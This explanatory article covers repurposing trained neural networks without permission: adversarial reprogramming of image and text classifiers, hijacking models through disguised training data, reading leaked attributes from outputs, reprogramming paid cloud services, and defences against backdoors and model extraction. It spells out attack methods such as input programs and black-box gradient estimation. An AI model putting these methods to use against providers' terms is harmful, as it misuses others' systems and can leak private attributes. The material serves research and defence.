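# How far trained machine-learning models can be repurposed, and whether complexity helps an attacker

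## What does it mean to use a trained network outside its original task?

Repurposing a trained machine-learning model means using it for a task other than the one it was trained for. Developers do this openly to save money, while attackers do it without the owner's permission. Much of the research builds on an experiment that Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein reported in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (2018). They used Inception V3, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, to identify handwritten digits without changing the model. They placed each 28-by-28-pixel digit at the center of a 299-by-299-pixel image and filled the rest with a pattern that was the same for every digit. The classifier still answered with its usual category names, but the researchers had decided beforehand that its first ten categories, including white shark and ostrich,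 would stand for the ten digits. Under this mapping, it correctly identified about 97.5% of digits that had not been used to find the pattern.

In this example, sorting photographs is the *original task* and reading digits is the *new task*. The fixed pattern is the *input program*, and the rule that converts labels such as "shark" and "ostrich" into digits is the *output mapping*. *Reprogramming* means repurposing a network in this way, by changing its inputs and relabelling its outputs while leaving the network unchanged.

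### What training settles and what it leaves open

Inception V3 is a neural network that takes in a picture as numbers, three brightness values for each pixel, or 268,203 numbers for a picture 299 pixels square. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear step, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The values inside one of these layers make up a feature vector. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each label the network can give, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score.

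The weights start out random. During training, developers feed the network examples with known labels and measure how wrong its scores are. They then compute the gradient, which is how much the error would rise or fall with a small change in each weight. They adjust all the weights slightly to lower the error, and repeat this many times. The same calculation works on inputs. Someone can keep the weights fixed and compute how to change each pixel to make a chosen label more likely, which is how Elsayed and colleagues found their pattern.

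A network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and components, not the values of its weights. Its capacity is the range of functions it could represent under some setting of those weights, and people often approximate it by counting the weights. Attack surface, a term from computer security, means all the points at which an attacker can influence a system or extract something from it. A network's attack surface includes everything from its training data to its outputs, and some of it may be things nobody thought to guard. *Data ordering attacks*, a post on the University of Cambridge's security blog, describes a way to poison a model without adding false examples, by controlling the order in which it receives the genuine ones.

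Training specifies a network's behaviour only on the training distribution, meaning the kind of input its examples came from. Most possible inputs fall outside it. The image classifier Inception V3 was trained on a little over a million photographs from the ImageNet collection, but with 256 brightness levels per value, the number of possible pictures of its input size has about 646,000 digits. The network returns a label for any of them. Nobody chose the labels for pictures outside the training distribution, but they aren't random, because the network's weights determine them. The detectors for edges and textures that it developed on photographs keep operating on pictures that resemble no photograph.

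Networks react sharply to small changes in their input, especially when the input lies slightly outside the training data. Attackers have long used this sensitivity to cause mistakes. *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey by Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), argues that it also makes a fixed network reusable, because a person can search for input changes that steer the network towards useful work.

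### Limits of three kinds

In a guest post on the same Cambridge blog, from around the start of 2021, Alex Shepherd asked, in light of the 2018 discovery, where the limits of unintended function lie in machine-learning models and whether the complexity of their architectures can work to an attacker's advantage. Both questions use words with several meanings. "Limits" is the easier to clarify, and may refer to what the network can do, what the attacker has the means to do, or what the owner permits.

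A network with frozen weights can compute only some functions of its input, whatever input program a person uses. The extreme case is a purely linear model, which has no nonlinear steps. Elsayed and colleagues point out that in such a model the pattern around the digit adds a fixed constant to each label's score, whatever the digit. The pattern can push the model towards one label, but it cannot change how the model treats the digit.

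The search for a pattern may also fail even when a suitable one exists. When Elsayed and colleagues tried to reprogram six untrained networks with random weights, only one came near the accuracy of its trained counterpart, and they could not tell whether good patterns were missing or just hard to find. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (Englert and Lazic, 2022) later showed that reprogramming works on untrained networks with suitable initial weights, so the earlier failures did not show a general limit on untrained networks. The cost of reprogramming also matters. Shepherd reports that Yun-Yun Tsai, Pin-Yu Chen and Tsung-Yi Ho spent less than 24 dollars reprogramming two cloud image-classification services to sort medical images, using only the services' outputs.

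The technique is the same whether or not the model's owner agreed to the new use. Ye and colleagues present altering inputs and relabelling outputs as an efficient way to adapt large models, because the number of values to learn depends on the task's inputs and outputs and hardly at all on the model's size. The same procedure becomes an attack when the provider's terms forbid the new task.

### Parasitic computing and weird machines

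Security researchers were getting computers to do unintended work long before anyone tried it on neural networks. In 2001, a group at the University of Notre Dame got web servers in North America, Europe and Asia to test solutions to a logic problem without breaking into any of them. The method, which the group called parasitic computing, relied on the checksum, a number sent with every message under TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, so that the receiver can detect damage. The receiving computer adds up the message in blocks of 16 bits, checks the total against the checksum and silently drops the message if they don't match.

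The Notre Dame problem had 16 unknowns, each either 0 or 1, arranged in eight pairs. Some pairs had to contain exactly one 1, the rest two. These conditions fixed the sum of each pair, so the researchers could work out the checksum of a correct solution without knowing the solution. They wrote that checksum into the header of each message and a candidate solution into its body. If the candidate was wrong, the sums disagreed and the server dropped the message. If it was right, the server treated the message as a meaningless web request and replied with an error page, so an error page meant the candidate was correct. The servers were only doing their ordinary job. The scheme was hopelessly inefficient, because each message took hundreds of machine cycles to send and receive but performed only a few additions.

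Weird machines are a related but more invasive kind of repurposing. Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) trace the idea through the hacker literature in *Exploit Programming*. In the textbook case, a program copies input into memory without checking its length, and an overlong input overwrites the address to which the program will jump next. Attackers learned to point that address at fragments of the program's own code, and then to chain fragments together, so that the crafted input became a program with those fragments as its instruction set. Bratus and colleagues regard a working exploit as a constructive proof that the target can perform a computation people had thought impossible for it.

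Dullien formally defines the idea in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. The paper treats software as a way to make a general-purpose computer imitate an intended machine, which has a definite set of states. Many states of the real computer correspond to neither a state of the intended machine nor a step between its states. If a bug or a hardware fault puts the computer into one of these "weird states", the software keeps applying its usual operations, and each further input acts as an instruction. The resulting computing device is called a weird machine.

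Reprogramming resembles this in that a crafted input acts as a program and the target's existing machinery executes it. The 2018 experiment also works as a constructive proof, since it got a photograph classifier to read digits. But a classic exploit can give an attacker control of the whole computer, whereas reprogramming, as Elsayed and colleagues note, gives no access to the host. The attacker gets only labels for digits. The network also doesn't enter a weird state in Dullien's sense. Inception V3 applies the same multiplications and additions to a patterned frame as to a photograph of a dog, so there is no bug to repair.

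In that respect the classifier is closer to the Notre Dame web servers, and Elsayed and colleagues describe reprogramming as a form of parasitic computing. It favors the attacker far more than the Notre Dame version did. Once the pattern exists, the attacker only has to add it to each input and look up the returned label, while the target does nearly all the calculation.

### Routes into a model

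Changing the inputs is only one way to repurpose a model. In *SnatchML*, Ghorbel, Bouzidi and colleagues (2024) leave the inputs unchanged. They compare the model's output scores for an unknown input with its scores for known examples of the new classes, and take the nearest match. In *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) disguise examples of the new task as ordinary training data, so that the owner unwittingly trains the model for both tasks. Either method is called *hijacking* when it is used against the owner's wishes. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can also change them directly, as developers do when they fine-tune a model.

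| Route | What the person does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs (reprogramming) | Adds an input program to every query and relabels the answers | Queries to the finished model; a view of its weights (white-box access) helps, but answers alone (black-box access) can suffice |
| Outputs | Reads the model's scores or inner values in a new way | Logits or feature vectors, plus at least one labelled example of each new class |
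| Training data | Slips disguised examples of the new task into the training set | A way to contribute training data, then ordinary queries |
| Weights (fine-tuning) | Retrains some or all of the weights on the new task | A copy of the weights, data for the task and hardware for training |

Ghorbel and colleagues use "black-box" to describe a service that returns its full set of logits, but many services return less. If a service returned only the winning label, their method would have very little to compare. Salem and colleagues need no knowledge of the target model, but they have to get access to its training data before the owner trains it.

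Ordinary adversarial examples differ from any of these. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong, for example by labeling a cat as a computer. Some attacks use one alteration for many inputs, such as a printed patch that makes classifiers output "toaster" whatever else is in view. In both cases the attacker wants a mistake, and often chooses the wrong answer in advance. Someone who reprograms a classifier to read digits wants correct answers they don't already have, so a single pattern has to produce the right answer for every digit. The pattern also doesn't need to be small or hidden.

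Transfer learning also aims to reuse a network for a new task, but it ordinarily lets the developer change weights or train a new final layer, which an outsider sending queries cannot do. The distinction is sometimes unclear, as Ghorbel and colleagues describe their own attack as a form of transfer learning on a frozen model.

### What could go wrong

Stolen computation is the most direct harm. Elsayed and colleagues imagine a spammer who uses an online photo service's classifier to solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Salem and colleagues put the price of hosting one's own model with Google in Europe at between 0.11 and 2.44 dollars an hour, so avoiding that expense seems to give an attacker only a modest motive.

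Breaking the provider's rules seems the more serious concern, since a repurposed model may do work that its provider forbids, on the provider's own machines. The provider could then be blamed. In one of Salem and colleagues' hypothetical examples, an attacker turns a harmless public image classifier into a tool for recognising faces in pornographic films, and the provider appears to be offering the service. Ghorbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which the model's operator is responsible for the misuse. The operator buys an emotion-recognition model from a trusted vendor for its security cameras, then uses the same model on the same video to track members of a minority, citing the vendor's compliance if anyone asks. An inspector would find no tampering with the model or its inputs.

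### Four meanings of "complexity"

In software security, Shepherd's question about complexity already has an answer from Dullien, who states without qualification that a complex program favours its attacker. Dullien's worked example is less simple. It compares two versions of a tiny server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret. One version keeps the entries in a plain array, and the other keeps them in linked lists, in which each entry holds the address of the next. An attacker who can flip a single bit of stored memory can extract someone else's secret from the linked lists, but Dullien proves that the same attacker gains no significant advantage against the array. The two versions do the same job, so whether the attack works depends on the choice of data structure.

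Complexity has even more meanings for neural networks. It can mean parameter count, the number of weights and other adjustable values. A network with more parameters than its original task needs is overparameterised. Ghorbel and colleagues hypothesise that their attack succeeds because this spare capacity learns patterns that happen to be useful for other tasks. Complexity can also mean architectural features, such as a memory that carries information from one step to the next. Two networks of equal size can differ in these features.

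Complexity can mean the richness of what a network learned, which is the only difference between a trained network and a random-weight copy with the same architecture and parameter count. It can also mean the number of input channels. A model that accepts images and documents as well as typed text gives an attacker more places to put a crafted input, even if it has no additional layers.

These properties often increase together. Developers usually train larger models on more data and may also design them to accept new kinds of input. If a larger model is easier to repurpose, the reason could be its size, the added data, or the new inputs.

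## How can inputs alone give a fixed network a new task?

An attacker who reprograms a network chooses only its inputs and how to read its answers. Elsayed and colleagues wrote these two choices as functions. The original network computes a function f, which takes a large photograph and returns a label. The attacker wants a different function g, which takes a small picture x, such as a handwritten digit, and returns the digit's value. One map, h_f, turns the small picture into an input that f accepts. Another, h_g, turns the label that comes back into an answer to the new task. The attack works to the extent that

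h_g(f(h_f(x))) = g(x)

for pictures the attacker hasn't seen before. Nothing in the equation limits how elaborate the two maps may be. With a powerful enough h_f, the attacker could solve the whole task before the network saw anything, and the result would reveal nothing about the network. The 2018 experiment is informative because both maps are so simple. Its h_f draws the small picture in the middle of a fixed pattern, and its h_g is a lookup table.

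### Building the program

In the digit experiment, the digit occupies 2,352 of the image's 268,203 values. The other 265,851 belong to the input program, P, which has the formula

P = tanh(W ⊙ M).

W is a block of adjustable numbers, one for every value in the image. M is a mask of the same shape, with 0 where the digit goes and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ means multiplying the two blocks entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1, the same range as the network's rescaled input images. For example, it turns 2 into about 0.96. Where M is 0, P is also 0, so adding P to the image leaves the digit unchanged. Elsayed and colleagues note that the mask isn't necessary and that they used it only to make the pictures easier to read.

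To find W, the attacker needs labelled digits and a measure of error. Suppose that "white shark" stands for the digit 2. For an image containing a 2, the attacker looks up the probability that the network gives to "white shark" and takes its negative logarithm. A probability of 1% gives an error of 4.6, and a probability of 90% gives an error of 0.1. The full quantity to minimise is

−log P(h_g(y) | X) + λ‖W‖²,

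where X is the digit with its frame and y is the correct digit. (Here P(… | X) is the network's probability, and h_g runs backwards, from digit to ImageNet label.) The second term adds up the squares of all the numbers in W and multiplies the total by a small constant λ, which was 0.05 when they taught the ordinary trained networks to read digits. This norm penalty discourages extreme values, so that the program is less likely to fit quirks of the training digits.

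The attacker then adjusts W in small steps, following the gradient. Computing the gradient requires white-box access because it means working backwards through the entire network. For Inception V3, Elsayed and colleagues took 60,000 steps with 400 digits in each, or 24 million passes through the network. All of this happens before the attack, when classifying a new digit takes a single pass.

### Why a linear model stays closed

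A small example shows why an input program can only shift a linear model's scores. A model labels an input of three pixels, each between 0 (dark) and 1 (bright), as "cat" or "dog". Two pixels, x₁ and x₂, hold the picture, and the attacker controls the third, θ. The model scores "cat" as x₁ and "dog" as x₂ − θ, and it outputs "cat" if the cat score is higher. The attacker's new task is to find out whether the first pixel is bright, with "cat" meaning yes.

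The table shows the cat score minus the dog score for each possible black-and-white picture. The last two columns are for a model with the same weights plus one nonlinear step that replaces a negative dog score with zero.

| Picture (x₁, x₂) | Right answer | Linear, θ = 0 | Linear, θ = 1 | Nonlinear, θ = 0 | Nonlinear, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | yes | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
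| 0, 1 | no | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the linear model, raising θ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to every row. The all-dark and all-bright pictures get equal values at every setting of θ, although one should be a "no" and the other a "yes". No program can separate them, and swapping the meanings of the labels doesn't help. In the nonlinear model, setting θ to 1 holds the dog score at zero whatever the second pixel is. The result then depends only on the first pixel, and the model classifies all four pictures correctly. The program has the same effect as setting the second pixel's weight to zero, without changing the model.

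The same holds for any linear model. With weights v for the picture x and u for the program θ, the model's score is v·x + u·θ, and the second term is the same for every picture. Reprogramming needs the program and the picture to interact, which requires a nonlinear step. Ordinary adversarial examples don't need this interaction, because pushing a score up or down is enough to cause a mistake.

This is the first exact link between a model's form and whether it can be repurposed, and it doesn't depend on size. The method fails on a linear model with a billion weights just as it does on the one with three pixels. Adding more linear layers doesn't help the attacker either, because a chain of linear steps is equivalent to a single linear step. A model must be nonlinear for the method to work, but even a nonlinear network may have no program for a particular task.

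### Results on trained networks

Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed six networks trained on ImageNet for several new tasks, each with ten possible answers. One task was to count the small squares in a picture, which showed between one and ten of them on a four-by-four grid. Others were to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, and tiny photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories.

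| New task | Accuracy across the six networks |
|---|---|
| Counting squares | 97.6–99.99% |
| MNIST digits | 95.0–97.5% |
| MNIST digits with shuffled pixels | 96.8–97.2% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 58.6–69.1% |

The digit results come from images that were not used to find the programs. Accuracy on the training digits was almost the same (97.8% against 97.5% for Inception V3), so the programs had not just memorised examples. The failure on CIFAR-10 is surprising because these networks are best at classifying photographs. As with the untrained networks, Elsayed and colleagues could not tell whether better programs existed.

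Digits and photographs both contain edges and curves, but that resemblance can't explain why a photograph classifier can read digits. The researchers rearranged the pixels of every digit in the same random order, which turned each one into a patch of speckle, and then trained new programs. Accuracy hardly changed, and for some networks it rose. The original training still seems to matter, since most of the random-weight networks did far worse.

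Together, the shuffled-digit and CIFAR-10 results suggest that the reprogrammed classifiers may have processed the small picture as a list of numbers, making little use of their ability to process images. Elsayed and colleagues compare their CIFAR-10 accuracy to that of typical fully connected networks, which have no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours and so would also be unaffected by shuffling. The 2018 experiments did not test this explanation directly.

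Adversarial training, a common defence against adversarial examples, barely helped. It adds deliberately altered images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. After reprogramming, an Inception V3 trained this way read 97.52% of digits correctly, against 97.53% for the ordinary version. The researchers used a weaker norm penalty on the adversarially trained network and 100,000 steps instead of 60,000, so it may have been slightly harder to reprogram. Adversarial training usually prepares a network for small changes to familiar images, but an input program can be as large as the attacker likes and surrounds an unfamiliar image.

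An attacker can disguise these strange images to make them harder for a provider to spot. Elsayed and colleagues shrank the frame in one experiment and made its pattern nearly invisible in another. They also shuffled a digit together with its program, scaled both down and added them to an ordinary photograph. Reprogramming still worked in each case, but with lower accuracy.

### From pictures to words and DNA

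Adding a pattern works for pixels but not for words, because there is no word halfway between "city" and "world". In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) instead replaced each symbol of the new input with a word that the target network knows, chosen by looking at a window of five neighbouring symbols. Their program is a table with a score for every combination of window position, input symbol and possible replacement. The table needs 397,650 scores to turn surnames, written in 66 different characters, into inputs for a question classifier with a vocabulary of 1,205 words.

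One of the target networks sorted questions by the kind of answer they needed, such as a person or a place. The researchers made it sort surnames by origin, with "location" standing for Scottish. The program turned "Murphy" into a meaningless string that included "world", "city" and "university", and the network labelled it a location. So this program did exploit what the network had learned, by translating features of Scottish-looking names into words that suggest places.

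Choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step, so there is no gradient to follow. With white-box access, Neekhara and colleagues solved this by feeding the network weighted blends of words during training and gradually sharpening the blends until each was close to a single word. In the black-box version, where they saw only the winning label, they used reinforcement learning. The program tried replacements at random, received +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and shifted towards the replacements that had led to correct answers.

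Across 15 combinations of network, original task and new task, white-box accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 99.7% and black-box accuracy from 68.6% to 95.0%. The lower white-box figures all come from classifying Arabic tweets as positive or negative, a task on which networks trained for the purpose reached only about 89%.

A program this elaborate might be solving the task by itself. To check this, the researchers trained a one-layer network with the same five-symbol window directly on each new task. It scored 72% on surnames, 84% on questions and 75% on tweets. White-box reprogramming scored higher in every case, so the target network must have been contributing. The black-box evidence is weaker, because three of the 15 programs did worse than the small network, which an attacker could have trained independently.

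In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2021), a largely overlapping team made image classifiers process text and DNA. Their program gives every word, or every letter of a DNA sequence, its own small square of learned pixels. It tiles these squares in order into an image 384 pixels wide, which it sends to the classifier. Each new label is represented by ten ImageNet labels, and its score is the highest of their scores.

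On text tasks, reprogrammed classifiers judged reviews and sorted news articles about as well as purpose-built models. This proves little, because simple statistics of how often each word occurred did about as well, scoring between 88% and 97%. DNA provides a better test. One task was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. The order of the letters matters there, so frequency statistics reached only 72%. A reprogrammed Vision Transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches, reached 95.3%, while the best model trained from scratch reached 93.3%. With 490 test sequences, that lead amounts to ten correct answers, so it's safer to call the two equal. On the other DNA task, which concerned the proteins that DNA wraps around, the reprogrammed transformer scored 82.6% and a purpose-built network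 scored 86.8%.

A classifier with few labels can also take on a task with many. The researchers used only three of the transformer's ImageNet labels, learned a weighted combination of their probabilities, and sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories with 96% accuracy. The attacker must see the probabilities for this to work, since the predicted label alone can distinguish only three cases.

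### Reprogramming a commercial service

Most companies don't publish the weights of the models they sell access to, so an attacker can't calculate the gradient directly. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing* (Tsai, Chen and Ho, 2020), the attacker estimates it from the model's outputs. They measure the error with the current program, nudge all of its numbers in a random direction, and measure again. The change in error shows whether that direction helps and by how much. One nudge gives a poor estimate for a program with hundreds of thousands of numbers, so the attacker averages over several. With q nudges, each step takes q + 1 queries for every image in the batch.

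Tsai and colleagues first tried this on public ImageNet classifiers, using only their output scores, and chose medical tasks with little training data. One was to identify people with autism from a 200-by-200 chart of correlations between regions of the brain. A reprogrammed ResNet 50 got 70.3% right, compared with 73.0% for a white-box program, which was trained with access to the network's weights, and 69.4% for the best published method they tested. Fine-tuning the same network gave 52.9%, hardly better than guessing, though that may reflect the difficulty of fine-tuning a large network on some 900 examples as much as the merits of reprogramming.

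They then moved to paid services. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, sold a moderation model that sorted pictures into five classes such as "gore", "drugs" and "safe". After 23,800 queries costing $23.04, the reprogrammed model identified autism with 67.3% accuracy. On Microsoft's Custom Vision service, they reprogrammed a traffic-sign classifier for $20.46 and report an accuracy of 67.8% in one place and 69.2% in another. The paper's figure of less than $24, which Shepherd repeats, is the cost for each service, and the two together cost about $43.50. The Microsoft experiment was less of an attack than it sounds, because the researchers had supplied the traffic-sign data and had the service train the model for them.

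The attack was inexpensive but may not have been worthwhile. For $31.68, it got the moderation model to grade eye damage from diabetes with 72.8% accuracy. A ResNet 50 trained from scratch on twice as many images got 73.4%. Each later use of a reprogrammed service also requires another query. These experiments show that an outsider can redirect a commercial model without seeing inside it, but someone with a graphics card might do about as well by training their own.

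### Are prompts input programs?

People now redirect models every day by typing instructions. Ye and colleagues argue that this is the same phenomenon as the patterned frame. They write every case as

f′(x) = O(f(I(x, c))),

where f is the fixed model, I changes the input, O interprets the output, and c is any extra context, such as an instruction. In reprogramming, I adds a learned pattern and O relabels the answers. In prompt tuning, the developer learns a few strings of numbers and inserts them among the model's internal representations of the words. In-context instruction, which includes giving a language model some worked examples before a question, uses text that a person wrote, and often needs no O at all because the reply is already in the right form.

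The formula shows where someone can intervene in a fixed model, but it is too broad to describe repurposing. If I and O do nothing, it describes ordinary use, so fitting the formula can't show that a model is doing something unintended. Ye and colleagues' verbal definition is stricter because it requires the new task to be "outside its original training task". Counting squares is plainly outside Inception V3's training. But developers train general-purpose language models to follow instructions, so a user who asks one for a translation is using it as intended.

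According to the survey, a learned prompt rarely works on a different model, even one of similar size, whereas written prompts may carry over more easily. A frame that makes Inception V3 count squares is fitted to that network's weights, while the sentence "count the squares" can work on any model that has learned what it means. The survey also cites evidence that reordering the examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy, which fits the idea that examples steer its computation, although such steering can still be intended.

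For a general-purpose model, then, the deployment has to define the original task, because training alone can't. If a shop installs a language model to answer questions about deliveries and a customer gets it to write an essay, the essay is well within the model's training but outside its assigned task. Whether that counts as repurposing depends on what the shop assigned and allowed, and the formula includes neither.

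### Privacy attacks and defences

Recent work uses reprogramming to learn about the model itself. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data, which may be private. In *Repromia*, Huang, Wang and Wang (2026) learn an input program that makes membership easier to detect. For language models, the program is a string of learned numbers placed before the text. They train it on texts known to be in or out of the training data, so that the model's predictions differ more between the two groups. They then score a new text by its least predictable words, because a model that has memorised a passage tends to give even these words unusually high probability.

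On WikiMIA, one of the two language benchmarks, the method identified 39% of the training texts on average, using passages of 128 words and a limit of 1% false alarms. The next-best method found 18%. On the other benchmark, MIMIR, it did little better than chance on most kinds of text. The usual measure there is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text, so guessing gives 50%. Most of the method's results fell between 49% and 58%. It did better on computer code, at 65% to 74%, but so did much simpler methods. A program trained to separate two sets of texts will use any difference between them, so success on one benchmark may not reflect memorisation alone.

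Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot see inside the model. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the method, because inserting learned numbers in place of words requires access to the layer that turns words into numbers. Ye and colleagues rule out such methods for black-box services.

Defenders can use reprogramming too. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence for someone who has bought an image classifier that may contain a backdoor, meaning that someone trained it to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a secret trigger appears in the picture. The buyer leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, trains a second network to redraw every incoming picture, and shuffles the labels, so that the classifier's "cat" might now mean "truck". The second network then has to redraw a picture of a truck so that the classifier labels it "cat", which tends to change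 the picture enough to destroy the trigger.

Across seven kinds of backdoor and two image collections, the defence cut the attacks' success rate from at least 81% to less than 3%. Accuracy on clean pictures fell by no more than three percentage points on CIFAR-10. Results on a set of ImageNet photographs were mixed, with a loss of 4.5 points in the worst case. The relabelling was essential, since six of the seven attacks still worked between 63% and 99.5% of the time when Chen and colleagues kept the original labels. Here the output mapping not only translates answers but also frees the second network from having to preserve the original picture. That network is also far more powerful than a fixed frame, so the result is weaker evidence of what the classifier can do with a simple program.

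*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) presents GraphRP, a defence against thieves who send a model many queries and train a clone on the answers. It protects graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them, such as accounts and payments. GraphRP compares the structure of each incoming graph with patterns from the training data. The model works normally if the graph resembles those patterns; otherwise, learned disturbances inside its layers distort the answer. The clones were up to 17% less accurate than under earlier defences.

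GraphRP is "reprogramming" only in a loose sense, since it alters values inside the network and only the model's owner can install it. It also relies on thieves sending unfamiliar graphs. A thief whose data closely resembled the owner's would look like an ordinary customer and might receive undistorted answers.

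## What can be learned from a model's ordinary outputs beyond its task?

Reprogramming repurposes a model by altering its inputs. Someone can also give a model ordinary inputs, leave its weights unchanged, and learn more from the numbers it returns than its developers intended. This works if those numbers contain information that the original task doesn't need. For example, a network that classifies faces as male or female doesn't need to identify anyone, but its internal values differ from face to face, and some of those differences recur whenever the same person appears.

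### Overlearning

Song and Shmatikov (2019) named this effect in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They considered a phone that runs the first layers of a network and sends only the resulting feature vector to a server, which runs the rest. Developers have proposed this split partly for privacy, since the photograph never leaves the phone. But an eavesdropper who sees the vector can still predict a sensitive attribute from it by running some labelled photographs of their own through the same first layers and training a small classifier on the resulting vectors.

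Song and Shmatikov tried this on seven networks. In the table, "guessing" means always naming the commonest answer.

| Original task | What the vectors revealed | Guessing | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a face (UTKFace photographs) | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% |
| Gender from a face (FaceScrub photographs) | Which of 500 people | 1.4% | 33.7% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% |
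| Author's age from a tweet | Which of 151 authors | 6.9% | 38.5% |
| Score from a written review | Which of 137 authors | 15.9% | 33.1% |
| Mortality risk from medical records | Age, in nine bands | 16.0% | 32.5% |
| Identity from a picture of a head | Whether two heads came from one photograph | 68.5% | 88.0% |

They report almost no correlation between the original labels and the leaked attributes. That is plausible for gender and race but not for gender and identity, because knowing who someone is normally means knowing their recorded gender. This error matters little here because knowing a person's gender could at most double the chance of guessing who they are, from 1.4% to 2.8%. Most of the 33.7% must therefore come from something else in the vector.

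In another test, Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, then tried to predict race from the vectors these classifiers produced for a mixed group. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0% whichever race was used for training, almost the same as with mixed training data. They conclude that a model can learn to recognise races absent from its training data. The results also fit a more modest reading, in which the eavesdropper's classifier learned about race from its own labelled faces and the gender network only had to preserve visible features such as skin tone. A network with random weights might have done that too, but they didn't test one.

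The same leftover information can help someone who has the weights. Song and Shmatikov kept a trained network's early layers, attached new final layers, and fine-tuned the result to predict the sensitive attribute, using 2% to 10% as much data as the original training. Compared with a network trained from scratch on the same small set, reusing the old layers raised accuracy by 7 to 15 percentage points for recognising people in FaceScrub and by 7 to 13 for identifying authors of tweets. On medical records, the reused networks did worse in three of five comparisons, by about a point at most, although Song and Shmatikov write that they always did better.

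Song and Shmatikov suspect that varied training data causes overlearning. They trained two gender classifiers on the same number of pictures, using pictures of 50 people for the first and 500 for the second. The second network's inner values moved further from their random starting point, which suggests that it learned more elaborate features for the same job. The networks had the same size and architecture, so any added complexity was in what the second one learned. Song and Shmatikov didn't report whether it also leaked more.

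### Matching outputs against references

An attacker doesn't even need to train a classifier. For SnatchML, the nearest-match method of Ghorbel and colleagues, it's enough to store the model's output for at least one labelled example of each new class. A fresh input x then gets the label of the nearest stored output:

new label of x = label of the reference xᵢ with the smallest δ(ζ(xᵢ), ζ(x)).

Here ζ is what the attacker can read, either the logits or a feature vector, and δ is a distance measure, such as straight-line distance.

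Suppose an emotion recogniser returns three logits, for "happy", "sad" and "surprised", and someone wants to use it to identify three people. They store one output for each person. Two new pictures produce the logits (3, 1, 1) and (1, 4, 1).

| Reference | Stored logits | Squared distance to (3, 1, 1) | Squared distance to (1, 4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (4, 1, 0) | 2 | 19 |
| Ben | (1, 3, 2) | 9 | 2 |
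| Cleo | (3, 0, 4) | 10 | 29 |

Suppose a method identifies people by comparing an emotion recogniser's logits for a new picture with those for reference pictures. If Ana is smiling in the new picture, as in her reference picture, the method identifies her. If she looks sad, the nearest reference is Ben's, because he looked sad when his was taken. Training pushes the logits to depend on the emotion and not on whose face it is, so the logits of a model that recognises emotions well may be poor for identifying people. Feature vectors from earlier layers usually keep more information about identity.

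Ghorbel and colleagues tested the method on several kinds of model. Some of their results follow, with chance levels calculated from the number of classes.

| Original task | New task | Chance | SnatchML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion from a face | Which of 40 people (Olivetti photographs) | 2.5% | Over 60% for two architectures |
| Emotion from a face | Which of 85 people (CK+ video frames) | 1.2% | Over 40% for the best architecture |
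| Pneumonia or healthy, from X-rays | Viral or bacterial pneumonia | 50% | Up to 78% |
| Type of heartbeat | Which of 90 people | 1.1% | 30% from one model's logits |
| Type of heartbeat | Which spoken digit, 0 to 9 | 10% | 23–26% |

The two results for faces may be too high. Elsewhere in the paper, the same two architectures identify the 40 people with 56% and 48% accuracy from feature vectors, and with only 32% and 23% from logits. In that part of the paper, SnatchML's best accuracy on the CK+ faces is 33%. A model trained on emotions and identities together reached up to 98% on CK+, so SnatchML fell far short of what a network can learn about those faces. On pneumonia, its accuracy was much closer to that of a model trained for both tasks.

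Some of the chance levels also need correcting. The paper gives 0.11% for identifying people from their heartbeats, but one in 90 is 1.1%, so the attack did about 27 times better than chance, not 270. For pneumonia, 50% is the right comparison only if the two types were equally common among the test images. Accuracy on spoken digits rises to between 61% and 64% when the attacker may name five candidates, but five digits picked at random from ten would include the right one half the time.

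The largest problem concerns ethnicity. Ghorbel and colleagues used models trained on age or gender to sort UTKFace photographs into five ethnic groups, and compared the models' accuracy of 27% to 42% with a chance level of 20%. Song and Shmatikov found that always guessing the most common race was right 42.5% of the time on the same collection. Unless Ghorbel and colleagues balanced the groups, that guess would have beaten all their ethnicity results.

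### Why unrelated tasks work at all

A heartbeat classifier has learned nothing about speech, and an ImageNet classifier nothing about telling people apart. Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that a trained network acts much like a random one on an unrelated task, and that random networks roughly preserve distances between inputs.

In the linear part of the first layer, each unit takes a weighted sum of the pixels, so its values for two pictures differ by the same weighted sum of their pixel differences. If the weights are random, with mean 0 and variance 1, the square of that sum equals on average the squared distance between the pictures. A single unit gives a poor estimate, but the average over k units has a typical error of about √(2/k), which is 4% for 1,000 units and 63% for five. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) extends this to all the distances within a set of points at once. The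 lemma also suggests why a long feature vector tends to be more useful to an attacker than a handful of logits.

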